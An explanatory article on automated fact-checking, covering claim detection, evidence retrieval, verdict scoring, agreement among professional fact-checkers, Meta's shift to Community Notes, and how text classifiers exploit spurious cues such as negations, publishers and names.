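# Automated and expert fact-checking, and how robust automated detection is

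## What fact-checking is and which parts have been automated

Fact-checking means establishing whether a public claim is true by tracing it to evidence. A claim here is a statement that evidence could show to be true or false, such as "unemployment fell last year" but not "the budget is a disgrace". The checker gives the claim a verdict, such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence", and usually publishes the reasoning. Since about 2014, computer scientists have built systems that do parts of this work by statistical prediction. Some of these systems score well on standard tests, but the tests don't measure how they perform on subjects, events or tricks that the tests did not contain.

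Internal fact-checking is the checking that publishers of newspapers, magazines and books do on their own text before publication. External fact-checkers check claims already in circulation, such as a line from a televised debate or a viral post, and publish the results. Organisations devoted to external fact-checking appeared in the United States in the early 2000s and spread to other countries over the following decade. PolitiFact, an American website, grades politicians' statements on a scale it calls the Truth-O-Meter. Full Fact does similar work in Britain, and news agencies such as Agence France-Presse (AFP) run their own fact-checking desks. Many of these organisations belong to the International Fact-Checking Network, whose members commit to a shared code of principles. Nearly all research on automation concerns external fact-checking.

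*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) reports that checking a single claim can take from several hours to several days, because a journalist has to search many sources, judge how reliable each one is and compare them. This makes fact-checking expensive, and a false post can reach most of its audience before the check is finished. No staff of realistic size could keep up with the volume of new material. Automation also looked more feasible by the early 2010s, because statistical agencies such as Eurostat were releasing their data in machine-readable form, so a program could in principle look up the figures. An earlier survey, *Automated Fact Checking* (2018), describes the field's aim as reducing the human burden, a fairly modest goal that doesn't require a machine to make the final judgment.

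### The four tasks

Guo and colleagues describe three stages of fact-checking (claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification) and split verification into giving a verdict and writing a justification. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) still uses these steps, under slightly different names. The slides for Vlachos's talk *Fact Checking as a Conversation* (2022) use an example simple enough to follow through all the steps, the claim that the United Kingdom has ten times as many immigrants as Italy.

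A sentence like that normally appears in the middle of a speech or a stream of posts, so a person or a system first has to pick it out. The usual criterion is check-worthiness, meaning that the general public would want to know whether the claim is true. Guo and colleagues give "Over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January" as an example of a check-worthy claim, in contrast to "water is wet". This criterion is subjective, and a system trained on journalists' past choices may well learn their blind spots too. Some researchers therefore ask only whether readily available evidence could settle the claim. "I woke up at 7 am today" fails that test because nobody can collect the evidence. The immigration claim meets both criteria.

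The retriever, the part of a system that selects documents likely to bear on a claim, then has to find figures for both countries. In Vlachos's example, both are in one small table, which gives 5.64 million for the UK and 5.03 million for Italy in 2016. But "number of immigrants" is ambiguous. It could mean people living in the country or people who arrived that year, and could count the foreign-born or only foreign citizens. The table could also be wrong, but most systems assume that their collection of documents, such as Wikipedia or search engine results, is reliable, and they treat a claim as true if it agrees with that collection.

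Next, the verifier processes the claim together with its evidence and outputs a verdict. Dividing 5.64 by 5.03 gives about 1.12, far below ten, and the ratio was even lower in the previous two years, so the evidence refutes the claim. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" for automated verdicts because the system usually hasn't checked whether the evidence itself is reliable.

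The last step is to explain the verdict to a reader. The explanation in Vlachos's example begins by saying that there are no data to support the claim. That statement alone would fit "not enough evidence" equally well, but the table refutes the claim. By Guo and colleagues' account, showing only the table would be a weak justification, because a reader also needs to see how the checker used it and what the checker assumed. Here, the explanation would need to state which count of immigrants the figures represent and show the division. Software can now write such an explanation fluently, but the result may be plausible without being faithful to how the system reached its verdict.

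Researchers began automating justification, the explanation of a verdict, relatively late. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues presented *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (2020) as the first study of how to generate these explanations automatically. They found that a model trained to produce verdicts and explanations together did better than one trained on each separately. By 2024, there was enough research on the subject for a survey, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi's *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking*.

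### From 106 claims to web search

Vlachos and Riedel (2014), in *Fact Checking*, defined the task for researchers in natural language processing as assigning a truth value to a claim made in a particular context. They reviewed 221 statements that PolitiFact and the British broadcaster Channel 4 had checked, and kept 106. They excluded claims about causes or the future, and claims whose verdict had depended on data that were not online. Among the easier claims left was an American congressman's statement that Crimea had been part of Russia until 1954, which a program could check using Wikipedia. A British chancellor's statement that real household disposable income was rising was among the harder ones, and Channel 4 had rated it half true because the answer depended on the period compared.

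Vlachos and Riedel doubted that a program could learn to give verdicts from the statements alone, since a statement does not contain the world knowledge needed to judge it. They saw more promise in matching new statements to ones journalists had already checked, which the *Washington Post* was trying at the time with its Truth Teller tool. However, this method catches only repetitions and paraphrases. They proposed turning each claim into questions, finding the answers in suitable sources and basing the verdict on those answers.

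Naeemul Hassan and colleagues at the University of Texas at Arlington began developing ClaimBuster in 2015. It only scored sentences from political debates by how much they deserved checking, and people did the checking. The early dataset for this work contained 1,571 statements from US presidential debates.

Automating verdicts required far more data. In 2017 the Liar dataset supplied 12,836 statements with PolitiFact's ratings, enough to train wording-only classifiers, which label a claim from its text without consulting evidence. It was little help for building systems that do consult evidence because, as *FEVER* (2018) explains, journalists give their sources in prose that a machine cannot readily use. The FEVER dataset instead contains about 185,000 claims that annotators wrote for the purpose and, where possible, linked to specific sentences in Wikipedia. *Automated Fact Checking in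 the News Room* (2019) describes a prototype platform, trained on FEVER, that searches a large document collection, sorts the sentences it finds into supporting, refuting and merely related, and combines them into a verdict.

The models were changing at the same time. A transformer is a neural network that processes each word of a text in relation to the others. From late 2018, researchers could take a transformer already trained on a large amount of general text, such as Google's BERT, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of a specific task. Fine-tuned transformers soon became the normal choice for finding claims and judging them. More recently, a single large language model with web search can pick out a claim, write the queries, read the results and produce a verdict with its justification, without being trained specifically on fact-checking data. All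 four tasks therefore now have automated versions. But when one model does everything, it is hard to tell whether a verdict came from the pages it retrieved or from what it learned in training.

### Scoring the verdicts

To measure any of these systems, researchers compare its verdicts with those that people have already given. Suppose there are 100 claims, with these invented counts:

| People's verdict | System: refuted | System: supported | System: not enough evidence | Total |
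|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 63 | 3 | 4 | 70 |
| Supported | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| Not enough evidence | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here (63 + 6 + 2) / 100, or 0.71. Precision and recall apply to one verdict at a time. The system labelled 80 claims refuted and was right about 63 of them, so its precision for "refuted" is 63/80, about 0.79. People had refuted 70 claims and the system caught 63, so its recall is 63/70, or 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

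$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which comes to 0.84 for "refuted". The same sums give 0.40 for "supported" and 0.20 for "not enough evidence". Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.48, with each verdict counting equally however rare it is.

The gap between the system's accuracy (0.71) and its macro-F1 (0.48) matters because fact-checkers mostly pick claims they suspect are false, so false claims outnumber true ones in many collections. A program that answered "refuted" to every one of these claims would have an accuracy of 0.70, almost the same as the system in the table, but a macro-F1 of 0.27.

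Neither number is strong evidence of how well a system would handle claims unlike the 100 in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it later processes, as when a verifier trained on claims about Wikipedia articles is applied to posts about a new virus. An adversarial attack is a change made to a claim or its evidence to produce a wrong verdict. For example, someone might reword the immigration claim as "Italy would need ten times its immigrants to match Britain", hoping that the verifier will no longer connect it with the table.

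### Meta's change of policy

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, was a major buyer of professional fact-checks, but it began to pull out while the automated tools were improving. For years it had run a programme that combined the work of outside fact-checkers with its own software. According to PolitiFact, a partner in the programme, Meta surfaced suspect material, the fact-checkers chose what to check by their own editorial standards, and Meta then cut the distribution of whatever they found misleading or false. On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme, starting in the United States, and have users write the corrections instead, according to PBS's *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025). The American programme closed that April. Meta also dropped some of the automation. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch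 that prevents misinformation from spreading* reported that the company had eliminated its misinformation-related demotions, which lowered the reach of suspect posts.

Meta's replacement, Community Notes, is modeled on a system on X. Volunteers propose short notes and rate one another's, and the software looks for notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful. A published note has no effect on a post's reach, as Jahangir (2026) reports in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*. Meta still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes.

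In *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation*, Mündges (2026) counts only 900 visible notes in the first six months of Meta's US program, compared with fact-checking labels on about 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union over a similar period. Mündges is arguing the European fact-checkers' case, and the comparison favors them because a single fact-check can label many copies of a post. The number of US notes has since risen. A Meta spokesperson gave Mantzarlis (2026) an average of 240 a day, and he collected 6,519 for *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, a review of the month before the November 2026 midterm elections. A language model classified about a quarter of them as concerning US politics, and Mantzarlis agreed with nine in ten of the labels he spot-checked. Many of the notes offered opinion or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

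Meta says that it now labels twice as many American posts a day as it did under its old fact-checking programme. They are mostly different from the posts that professionals fact-check. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found a note on 3.0% of them; the figure for X was 20.5%. This is evidence against the idea that notes replace the professionals' work, though it doesn't show that the notes are wrong, and professional organisations don't all choose the same claims either.

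The professional programme was still running outside the United States in September 2026, when Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America as a step towards replacing the programme there. The company gave no timeline. During the tests, users cannot see the notes and fact-checking in the region continues unchanged, according to Expansión's *Meta prueba sus notas de comunidad en México* (2026). The tests do not include Brazil, Meta's largest market in the region. La Nación's *Meta comienza a probar el reemplazo de la verificación de datos* quotes Meta as saying that it will switch a country over once it is confident that the product works. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected within a day, arguing that the volunteers' notes often rely on professional fact-checks, as reported in The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks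 Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

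## How a professional reaches a verdict, and how often professionals agree

Automated systems are scored against professional fact-checkers' verdicts, so the meaning of a score depends partly on how professionals reach those verdicts and how often two of them agree. The *International Fact-Checking Network fact-checkers' code of principles* (2016) commits the network's members to explaining publicly how they select, research, write, edit, publish and correct their work. Facebook made signing the code a minimum condition for its fact-checking partners.

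As British prime minister, Boris Johnson claimed that more people were in work than before the Covid-19 pandemic. Full Fact checked the claim and found it wrong, but had great trouble getting it corrected, The Freelance's *Correcting the record* reports.

### From the claim to the correction

Fact-checkers begin by choosing a claim. PolitiFact considers whether a statement contains a verifiable fact, seems misleading, is significant, is one others are likely to repeat, and would make a typical person wonder if it is true (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023, *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*). Full Fact considers prominence and reach, so it is more likely to write about a prime minister on national radio than a councillor on local radio. In a survey of fact-checking organisations described in *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack*, 93% said they consider whether a claim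 could cause specific harm, 83% whether it has a large audience, and 81% whether it comes from someone influential.

The checker then has to decide what the claim means. According to Full Fact's *How we fact check*, its staff check the underlying assumption as well as the evidence, because correct information can support a misleading point. PolitiFact pays close attention to the wording. In Johnson's claim, most listeners would take "in work" to include the self-employed, but a defender could say that he meant employees. The verdict depends on which reading the checker adopts, so the checker has to use judgement before looking up any figures.

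Full Fact next contacts the claimant, unless the source is self-evident, to ask where the claim came from and to offer a right of reply. PolitiFact goes further and puts the burden of proof on the speaker, according to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*. A politician who can't produce a source is therefore at a disadvantage, whereas an automated verifier that finds nothing would normally answer "not enough evidence", which isn't one of PolitiFact's six ratings.

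Checkers then consult primary sources, such as official statistics and original government reports, and interview experts. In Johnson's case, the number of workers on company payrolls had risen above its pre-pandemic level, but the number of self-employed people had fallen, and so had the total number in paid work. Both sets of figures were sound, so the checker had to decide which was the fair comparison. The total is the better choice because the claim was about people in work, and a worker who moves from self-employment to a payroll raises the payroll count but not the total. The head of the Office for Statistics Regulation and the chair of the UK Statistics Authority took the same view, and both sent letters about the issue.

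PolitiFact chooses the label last, after the reporter has gathered the data and spoken to the experts. It defines "Mostly False" as a statement that "contains an element of truth but ignores critical facts", and "False" as one that is not accurate. Johnson's claim could reasonably get either label, because the payroll figure is an element of truth but the sentence as he said it was inaccurate. *Fact-checking what matters* (2026) proposes judging such cases by the effect on someone who believes the claim. A claim that gets the type of a plane wrong is only narrowly false if it leaves the reader's understanding intact, while one that names the wrong winner of an election is substantively false. Johnson's error was substantive by that test, since someone who believed him would think that employment had recovered when it had not.

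Editors review the label before publication. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that editors and reporters at PolitiFact settle the rating by consensus, while at RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia three experts do the checking and the whole team decides the verdict. This should catch careless errors and keep ratings consistent within an organisation, but it doesn't make them consistent across organisations.

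The network's code also requires members to correct their own mistakes openly, and Full Fact asks the people it checks to do the same. It wrote to Johnson, who eventually admitted to a committee of MPs that he had been using the statistic incorrectly. He told them he was correcting the record, but he hadn't done so officially when The Freelance published its account. Other requests have succeeded. Full Fact's *After we fact check* describes how Helen Morgan, a Liberal Democrat MP, used an improved parliamentary system to correct her figures on hospital waiting lists after the charity contacted her.

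### How much gets checked

Such a slow procedure can cover only a small part of what public figures say. Local American fact-checkers published 976 fact-checks between January 2022 and that November's elections, covering just over 1,300 claims. Duke Reporters' Lab estimates in *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* that thousands more went unchecked. The number of fact-checking projects has also begun to fall. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counts 437 active worldwide, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. More than 30 stopped publishing in 2025, and only 10 started.

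Organisations also choose different claims to check. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) cites a dataset of debate sentences that combines the choices of nine fact-checking sources. Only one of its 880 sentences was picked by all nine, and 97 were picked by four.

In *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) measured how often two large American organisations, Snopes and PolitiFact, checked the same claims over a longer period. They used 11,639 fact-checks by Snopes and 10,710 by PolitiFact, all published between January 2016 and August 2022. A program compared the wording of the claims, giving more weight to rarer words, and counted two claims as a match if their similarity passed a threshold. It found a PolitiFact match for 749 of the Snopes claims (6.4%) and a Snopes match for 722 of the PolitiFact claims (6.7%). The often-cited figure of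 6.5% comes from these results.

That figure is an estimate. When Lee and colleagues tested the program on claims that people had matched by hand, 75% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 69% of the true matches. If those rates held for the whole collection, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel and the true overlap would be about 7%. But the researchers chose the threshold using the same claims, so the program may have been less accurate on others.

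Snopes and PolitiFact can check few of the same claims without disagreeing about what is true, because Snopes follows its readers' interests across many subjects while PolitiFact concentrates on politics. The overlap can be much larger when one organisation tries to cover everything. *The Washington Post* set out to catalogue all of Donald Trump's false or misleading statements during his first presidency and listed 30,573. Markowitz and colleagues took 513 of his statements that PolitiFact had rated "Half True" or worse and found 77.4% of them in the *Post*'s database.

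### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement between two organisations that check the same claims is the share of verdicts that match, but some verdicts would match even if both labelled claims at random. Suppose two checkers label 100 claims true or false. They agree that 60 are false and 20 are true. They disagree on the other 20, and each checker labels ten of those false. Their observed agreement, $p_o$, is 0.80.

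Each checker has said "false" 70 times and "true" 30 times. If they had handed out labels at those rates without reading the claims, both would have said "false" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of them and "true" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so chance agreement, $p_e$, is 0.58. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the checkers covered:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52.$$

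Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Fleiss's kappa applies the same idea to three or more checkers.

Kappa depends on the mix of verdicts, so it must be interpreted carefully for fact-checks. If the two checkers had agreed on 78 false claims and 2 true ones, and still disagreed on the other 20, with each calling 10 of them true, they would again agree on 80%, but chance agreement would be 0.79 and kappa only about 0.05. A low kappa can therefore partly reflect fact-checkers' preference for checking suspect claims. Ordinary kappa also gives a disagreement between "Half True" and "Mostly False" the same weight as one between "True" and "False".

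### What the comparisons found

Chloe Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Post*'s Fact Checker column, which gives misleading statements one to four "Pinocchios". Lim collected 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 325 from the *Post*, all about candidates in the 2016 presidential race, and found 77 claims that both had checked. On a five-point scale, the two gave the same rating to 49 of the 77, with a kappa of 0.47. They agreed well on clearly true or clearly false claims, but much less often on claims in the middle of the scale. The figures appear in The Washington Stand's *Studies Show Professional Fact-Checking Is Subjective* (2024). Its publisher, the Family Research Council, is a conservative advocacy group with its own grievance against fact-checkers, but the kappa also appears in the academic literature.

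An early version of Lim's study drew mocking headlines for its finding that 14 of 70 statements received "completely opposite" ratings. Poynter (2017) checked the full scales and found no statement that one organisation had rated fully true and the other fully false. The opposite ratings appeared because Lim had merged the labels into two groups, counting "Half True" and two Pinocchios as true, and "Mostly False" and three Pinocchios as false. Four statements that PolitiFact called "Mostly False" and the *Post* gave two Pinocchios were therefore counted as opposites, although the ratings were adjacent.

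Lee and colleagues reached a far more favourable result. Snopes and PolitiFact gave identical ratings to 521 of the 749 matched claims, or 69.6%. The researchers then read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed:

| Reason | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more labels | 98 | Snopes can use "Miscaptioned", "Scam" or "Satire" |
| Different focus | 59 | Congress gave itself a 21% pay rise: "False" at Snopes, "Mostly False" at PolitiFact |
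| Not really the same claim | 57 | Five people died in the Capitol riot; only one person died that day |
| Different dates | 13 | The rapper DMX had a Covid vaccine days before his heart attack: "Unproven", then "False" three days later |
| Contradiction | 1 | Ben Carson wanted illegal immigrants caught voting to lose their citizenship: "Mostly True" at Snopes, "Mostly False" at PolitiFact |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the two organisations contradicted each other only once, which is a generous count. In the pay-rise case, both found that salaries had not changed since 2009, but PolitiFact gave some credit for an increase in lawmakers' office budgets. They differed on how strict the label should be, and this would count as an error in a test that requires exact labels. The researchers also looked for false matches only among the pairs that disagreed, so the 521 agreements could still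 include pairs of different claims on the same subject that both happened to be false.

The one contradiction came from different readings of the word "anyone". Carson had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should face deportation and lose citizenship. Snopes took this to refer to immigrants, while PolitiFact argued that it could include any American.

Markowitz and colleagues also found that fact-checkers broadly agreed but differed on how false a claim was. For the 109 Trump statements rated on both scales, the correlation between PolitiFact's rating and the *Post*'s number of Pinocchios was 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Most differences were by a single step. Agreement was nearly perfect on claims that PolitiFact rated "Pants on Fire", its harshest label, but the Pinocchios for "Half True" claims looked almost random. When Trump said that he had won awards for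 environmental protection, the *Post* gave him four Pinocchios, but PolitiFact rated the claim "Half True" because he had received an award for donating land in New York State.

Their evidence on whether fact-checkers agree about what is true or false is weaker than it looks, because the *Post*'s database held only statements that it considered false or misleading. Any statement that the *Post* had checked and found accurate would be missing, and the 22.6% of PolitiFact's statements that were not in the database may include some of these. A separate sample of 100 PolitiFact statements gives better evidence. Snopes had also checked 8 of them and FactCheck.org 21, and the fact-checkers never disagreed about whether a statement was true or false. In the comparison with the *Post*, the limited range of ratings probably also lowered the correlation, since the sample left out everything PolitiFact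 had rated "True" or "Mostly True".

All these studies depend on claims that both organisations chose to check, and organisations may prefer claims that they can settle. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) removed that choice by having three professionals research the same 207 articles, which Facebook's software had picked out as candidates for fact-checking. Each professional labelled every article true, misleading, false or impossible to tell. All three gave the same label to 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.38. Their more detailed accuracy scores were less closely correlated on political articles (0.56) than on other articles (0.69). A later experiment, *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, had six hired professionals assess articles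 soon after publication. By The Washington Stand's account, the professionals were unanimous on 44.6% of 265 articles, with a kappa of 0.42.

At the other extreme, *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) found that professional fact-checks that users had linked to the same tweet agreed 97.9% of the time. The comparison covered only whether a tweet was misleading, and included only tweets for which someone had already found a published fact-check. The high and low figures are compatible because professionals agree well on whether a claim they have both chosen is broadly true or false, but much less well when they must label every claim they are given or decide how misleading it is.

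### The dispute over epistemology

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checkers often treat a statement containing several facts as though it contained one, and that they give verdicts on predictions before the events have happened. They also criticised how fact-checkers select statements. They thought these practices rest on a naive assumption that political facts are unambiguous and leave no room for genuine debate. A checker who assumes this will tend to see politicians as liars when they interpret the evidence differently.

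Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had themselves been selective, because they drew examples from outlets that did not fact-check regularly or consistently. She added that they offered anecdotes without measuring how common the faults were. She reported that fact-checkers reached highly consistent verdicts on political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns. However, she treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same because, she told Poynter, the *Post*'s and PolitiFact's scales did not correspond well.

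Amazeen's evidence counts against the charge that verdicts are arbitrary. It is weaker against the charge of naivety, because checkers who share the same assumptions will agree even where those assumptions are wrong. The objection is also stronger for some claims than for others. The difference between payroll jobs and total employment doesn't depend on anyone's politics, and Johnson himself conceded the point. A claim about the consequences of the national debt involves causes and forecasts, and fact-checkers do disagree about those. Morgan Marietta and colleagues (2015) compared three fact-checkers and found that they agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the debt. Vlachos and Riedel avoided much of this difficulty by leaving causes and predictions out of their early dataset.

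### Professional verdicts as an answer key

Disagreement between checkers makes a machine's accuracy score harder to interpret. In the kappa example, a system that copied the first checker perfectly would be 80% accurate when scored against the second. If another system reached 84%, it might be better at judging whether claims are true, or it might only have learned how strict the second checker tends to be. The latter is a real possibility when the system has trained on thousands of verdicts from the second checker's organisation.

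Allen and colleagues warn against relying on a single fact-checker, and a simple calculation supports their warning. If two equally good checkers choose between true and false, make independent mistakes and agree on 80% of claims, each must be right about 89% of the time (assuming they do better than chance). A majority of three such checkers would be right about 96% of the time. The gain is smaller when they make the same mistakes, for instance because they all rely on one faulty source.

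Researchers deal with disputed claims in several ways. The experiment on online searches used the most common verdict of its six professionals. In *NewsBench* (2026), where experts reached only 0.39 on alpha, a measure similar to kappa, a top tier of experts settled the labels. Arya, Yenne and Kumar hired seven professionals for *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (2026) and also scored their system separately on claims with a unanimous verdict. Such claims have more reliable labels, but they are also easier to judge. Keeping only unanimous cases would discard half the articles in Allen and colleagues' sample, probably the half on which a newsroom would most want help.

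Merging rating labels into true and false can change which answers count as correct. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) counts Snopes's "mixture" rating as false, whereas Lim's early draft counted PolitiFact's "Half True" as true. A system's answer about a half-true claim could therefore be right under one scheme and wrong under the other. Reporting results for the middle categories separately would at least show how much of a score depends on this choice.

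The claims in the answer key are also an unusual sample. FactCheck.org typically stops work when a claim appears to be true, and only about 11% of PolitiFact's articles in Lee and colleagues' data had a "True" or "Mostly True" rating, compared with nearly 29% at Snopes. A test based on PolitiFact's verdicts therefore includes few true claims and gives a poor estimate of how often a system would wrongly reject ordinary accurate statements. The date of the verdict also matters. A system that answered "not enough evidence" about DMX's vaccination on 9 April 2021 would have matched Snopes that day, but a researcher who took the answer key from PolitiFact's later article would mark it wrong.

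## Classifiers that judge a claim from its wording

Once professionals have labelled enough texts, a wording-only classifier is the cheapest automated system to build from them. It learns which words and phrases accompanied each verdict and labels a new text by its resemblance to the old ones, without looking anything up. Much of the research uses these classifiers to sort whole news articles into "real" and "fake", but the method is the same for a single claim.

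### From words to a probability

Training starts from texts with known labels, say $y = 1$ for false and $y = 0$ for true. A program turns each text into numbers. In the simplest version, a bag of words, $x_j$ is the number of times the $j$-th word of the vocabulary occurs in the text, and word order is ignored. Logistic regression gives each word a weight $w_j$, adds up the weights of the words present and converts the total into a probability that the text is false:

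$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j w_j x_j\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The constant $b$ sets the probability for a text with no informative words. The program adjusts $b$ and the weights step by step to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty added up over all the training texts:

$$L = -\sum_i \big[\, y_i \ln p_i + (1 - y_i) \ln (1 - p_i) \,\big].$$

The penalty is small when the classifier gives the right label a high probability, and grows steeply as that probability approaches zero. A fine-tuned transformer replaces the word counts with an embedding, a list of numbers computed from the text that also reflects word order and context. Training now adjusts the network as well, but the last step and the penalty stay much the same, and neither formula includes a term for evidence.

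A classifier can learn to judge a post by a name it mentions. In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) counted the names in posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. Of the posts from 2010 to 2017 that mentioned Hong Kong, 73% were fake. Suppose that "Hong Kong" is a classifier's only informative feature, and that 25% of the posts without it are fake. Cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier's probabilities match these proportions, which requires a bias of $b = \ln(0.25/0.75) \approx -1.10$ and a weight of about 2.09 for the name. Training will produce that weight because it reduces the average cross-entropy on the Hong Kong posts from 1.09 to 0.58.

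This classifier would label as false the true statement that a bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau opened in October 2018, because the total is −1.10 + 2.09 = 0.99 and $\sigma(0.99)$ is about 0.73. A false post about a bridge somewhere else would score 0.25 and pass as true. Among the 2018 posts in Zhu and colleagues' data, only 27% of those mentioning Hong Kong were fake. The toy classifier would call all of them fake and be wrong about 73% of the time.

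### Annotators, sources and names

A classifier like this can still score well, because the test texts usually come from the same collection as the training texts and share its accidental patterns. Some of these patterns come from the people who wrote the examples. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims in FEVER without showing it any of the evidence. It chose the correct verdict from three options for 61.7% of the claims, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same verdict. A leading system that read the evidence scored only about eight percentage points higher than BERT.

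FEVER's annotators made many of the false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. In the training data, 83% of the uses of "did not" and 90% of the uses of "yet to" were in refuted claims. BERT might also have drawn on facts from Wikipedia, which was part of its earlier training. To estimate how much such information helps, Schuster and colleagues trained another model twice, once with word embeddings learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the learned embeddings and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of its advantage over guessing came from FEVER itself.

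They then wrote a test set, the symmetric test set, in which the wording of the claim gives nothing away. For each pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair with the same verdict but the opposite facts, and crossed the two:

| | Real evidence: Aristotle joined Plato's Academy in Athens | Invented evidence: he never visited the city |
|---|---|---|
| "Aristotle spent time in Athens" | Supported | Refuted |
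| "Aristotle did not visit Athens" | Refuted | Supported |

Every claim now appears once with each verdict, so a classifier that reads only the claim can do no better than chance. The set has 956 pairs, and two people who labelled a sample of them agreed with the intended verdicts 94% of the time. Schuster and colleagues tested three verifiers that read both the claim and the evidence. These scored between 80.8% and 86.2% on ordinary FEVER claims, but between 55.9% and 58.7% on the newly written pairs. A system that receives evidence can therefore still be judging mostly by the claim. Some of the drop may instead occur because half of the evidence in the set is invented and contradicts what a model such as BERT has learned about the world.

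Claims that were not written for a dataset also have cues in their wording. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that on MultiFC and Liar-Plus, two collections of real claims from fact-checking sites, a model trained on the claims alone did better than one that also received a second text. The second text in those collections is not proper evidence, which makes the result less damning. But Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, found that claim-only classifiers did better than evidence-based systems on a set of social-media claims about climate.

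In collections of news articles, the most useful cue is often the publisher. Labelling articles one by one is slow, so many datasets give every article the rating of the site it came from. An accurate *Daily Mail* report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen counts as unreliable in one of them, because the *Daily Mail* has a low rating. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, measured what classifiers learn from such labels. They compared the usual random split, in which articles from one site land in both the training and the test data, with a split in which no site appears in both. They also went back to the random split and shuffled the ratings among the sites, so that a label said nothing about reliability. Guessing would score 50% in every column:

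| Classifier | Random split | No shared sites | Shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title only | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa, title only | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

RoBERTa is a transformer similar to BERT. Its 95.0% on meaningless labels is the most informative result in the table, because it could only score that high by recognising which site an article came from. Its 80.4% on unfamiliar sites is an average over five runs that ranged from below 60% to above 90%. RoBERTa did better on sites that resembled those with the same label in its training data, so it may not catch a new kind of site. Most of its mistakes were on political news, and it was more often right about sport.

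Zhou and colleagues also looked at FakeNewsNet, whose labels come from PolitiFact and from GossipCop, a site that checked celebrity rumours. The words "brad", "pitt" and "jenner" were among those that counted most heavily towards "unreliable". A logistic regression on the titles reached about 78% accuracy, and a BERT model with the full articles reached only 81%. The gap is so small that models can probably do well on this dataset by relying on crude cues.

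A name's association with fake news also changes over time. In Zhu and colleagues' Weibo data, only 3% of the posts about Donald Trump from 2010 to 2017 were fake, but 67% of those from 2018 were. For the footballer Lionel Messi, the share rose from none to 89%. The early figures come from 29 posts about Trump and 8 about Messi, so they are better as illustrations than as estimates. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear decline in performance when they tested classifiers trained on 2018 articles month by month through 2019. This is most likely because their labels applied to whole sites, whose ratings and house styles change slowly, while Zhu and colleagues' labels applied to individual posts.

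### Style and machine-written text

Language models make writing style less useful for detecting falsehood, because a model writes in much the same style whether the content is true or false, and honest writers use the same models as dishonest ones. Researchers had hoped that stylometry, the statistical study of style, would identify falsehood as it has long helped to identify authors. Style seemed a better cue than a name, because untrustworthy outlets do tend to be more sensational and people often write differently when they are lying.

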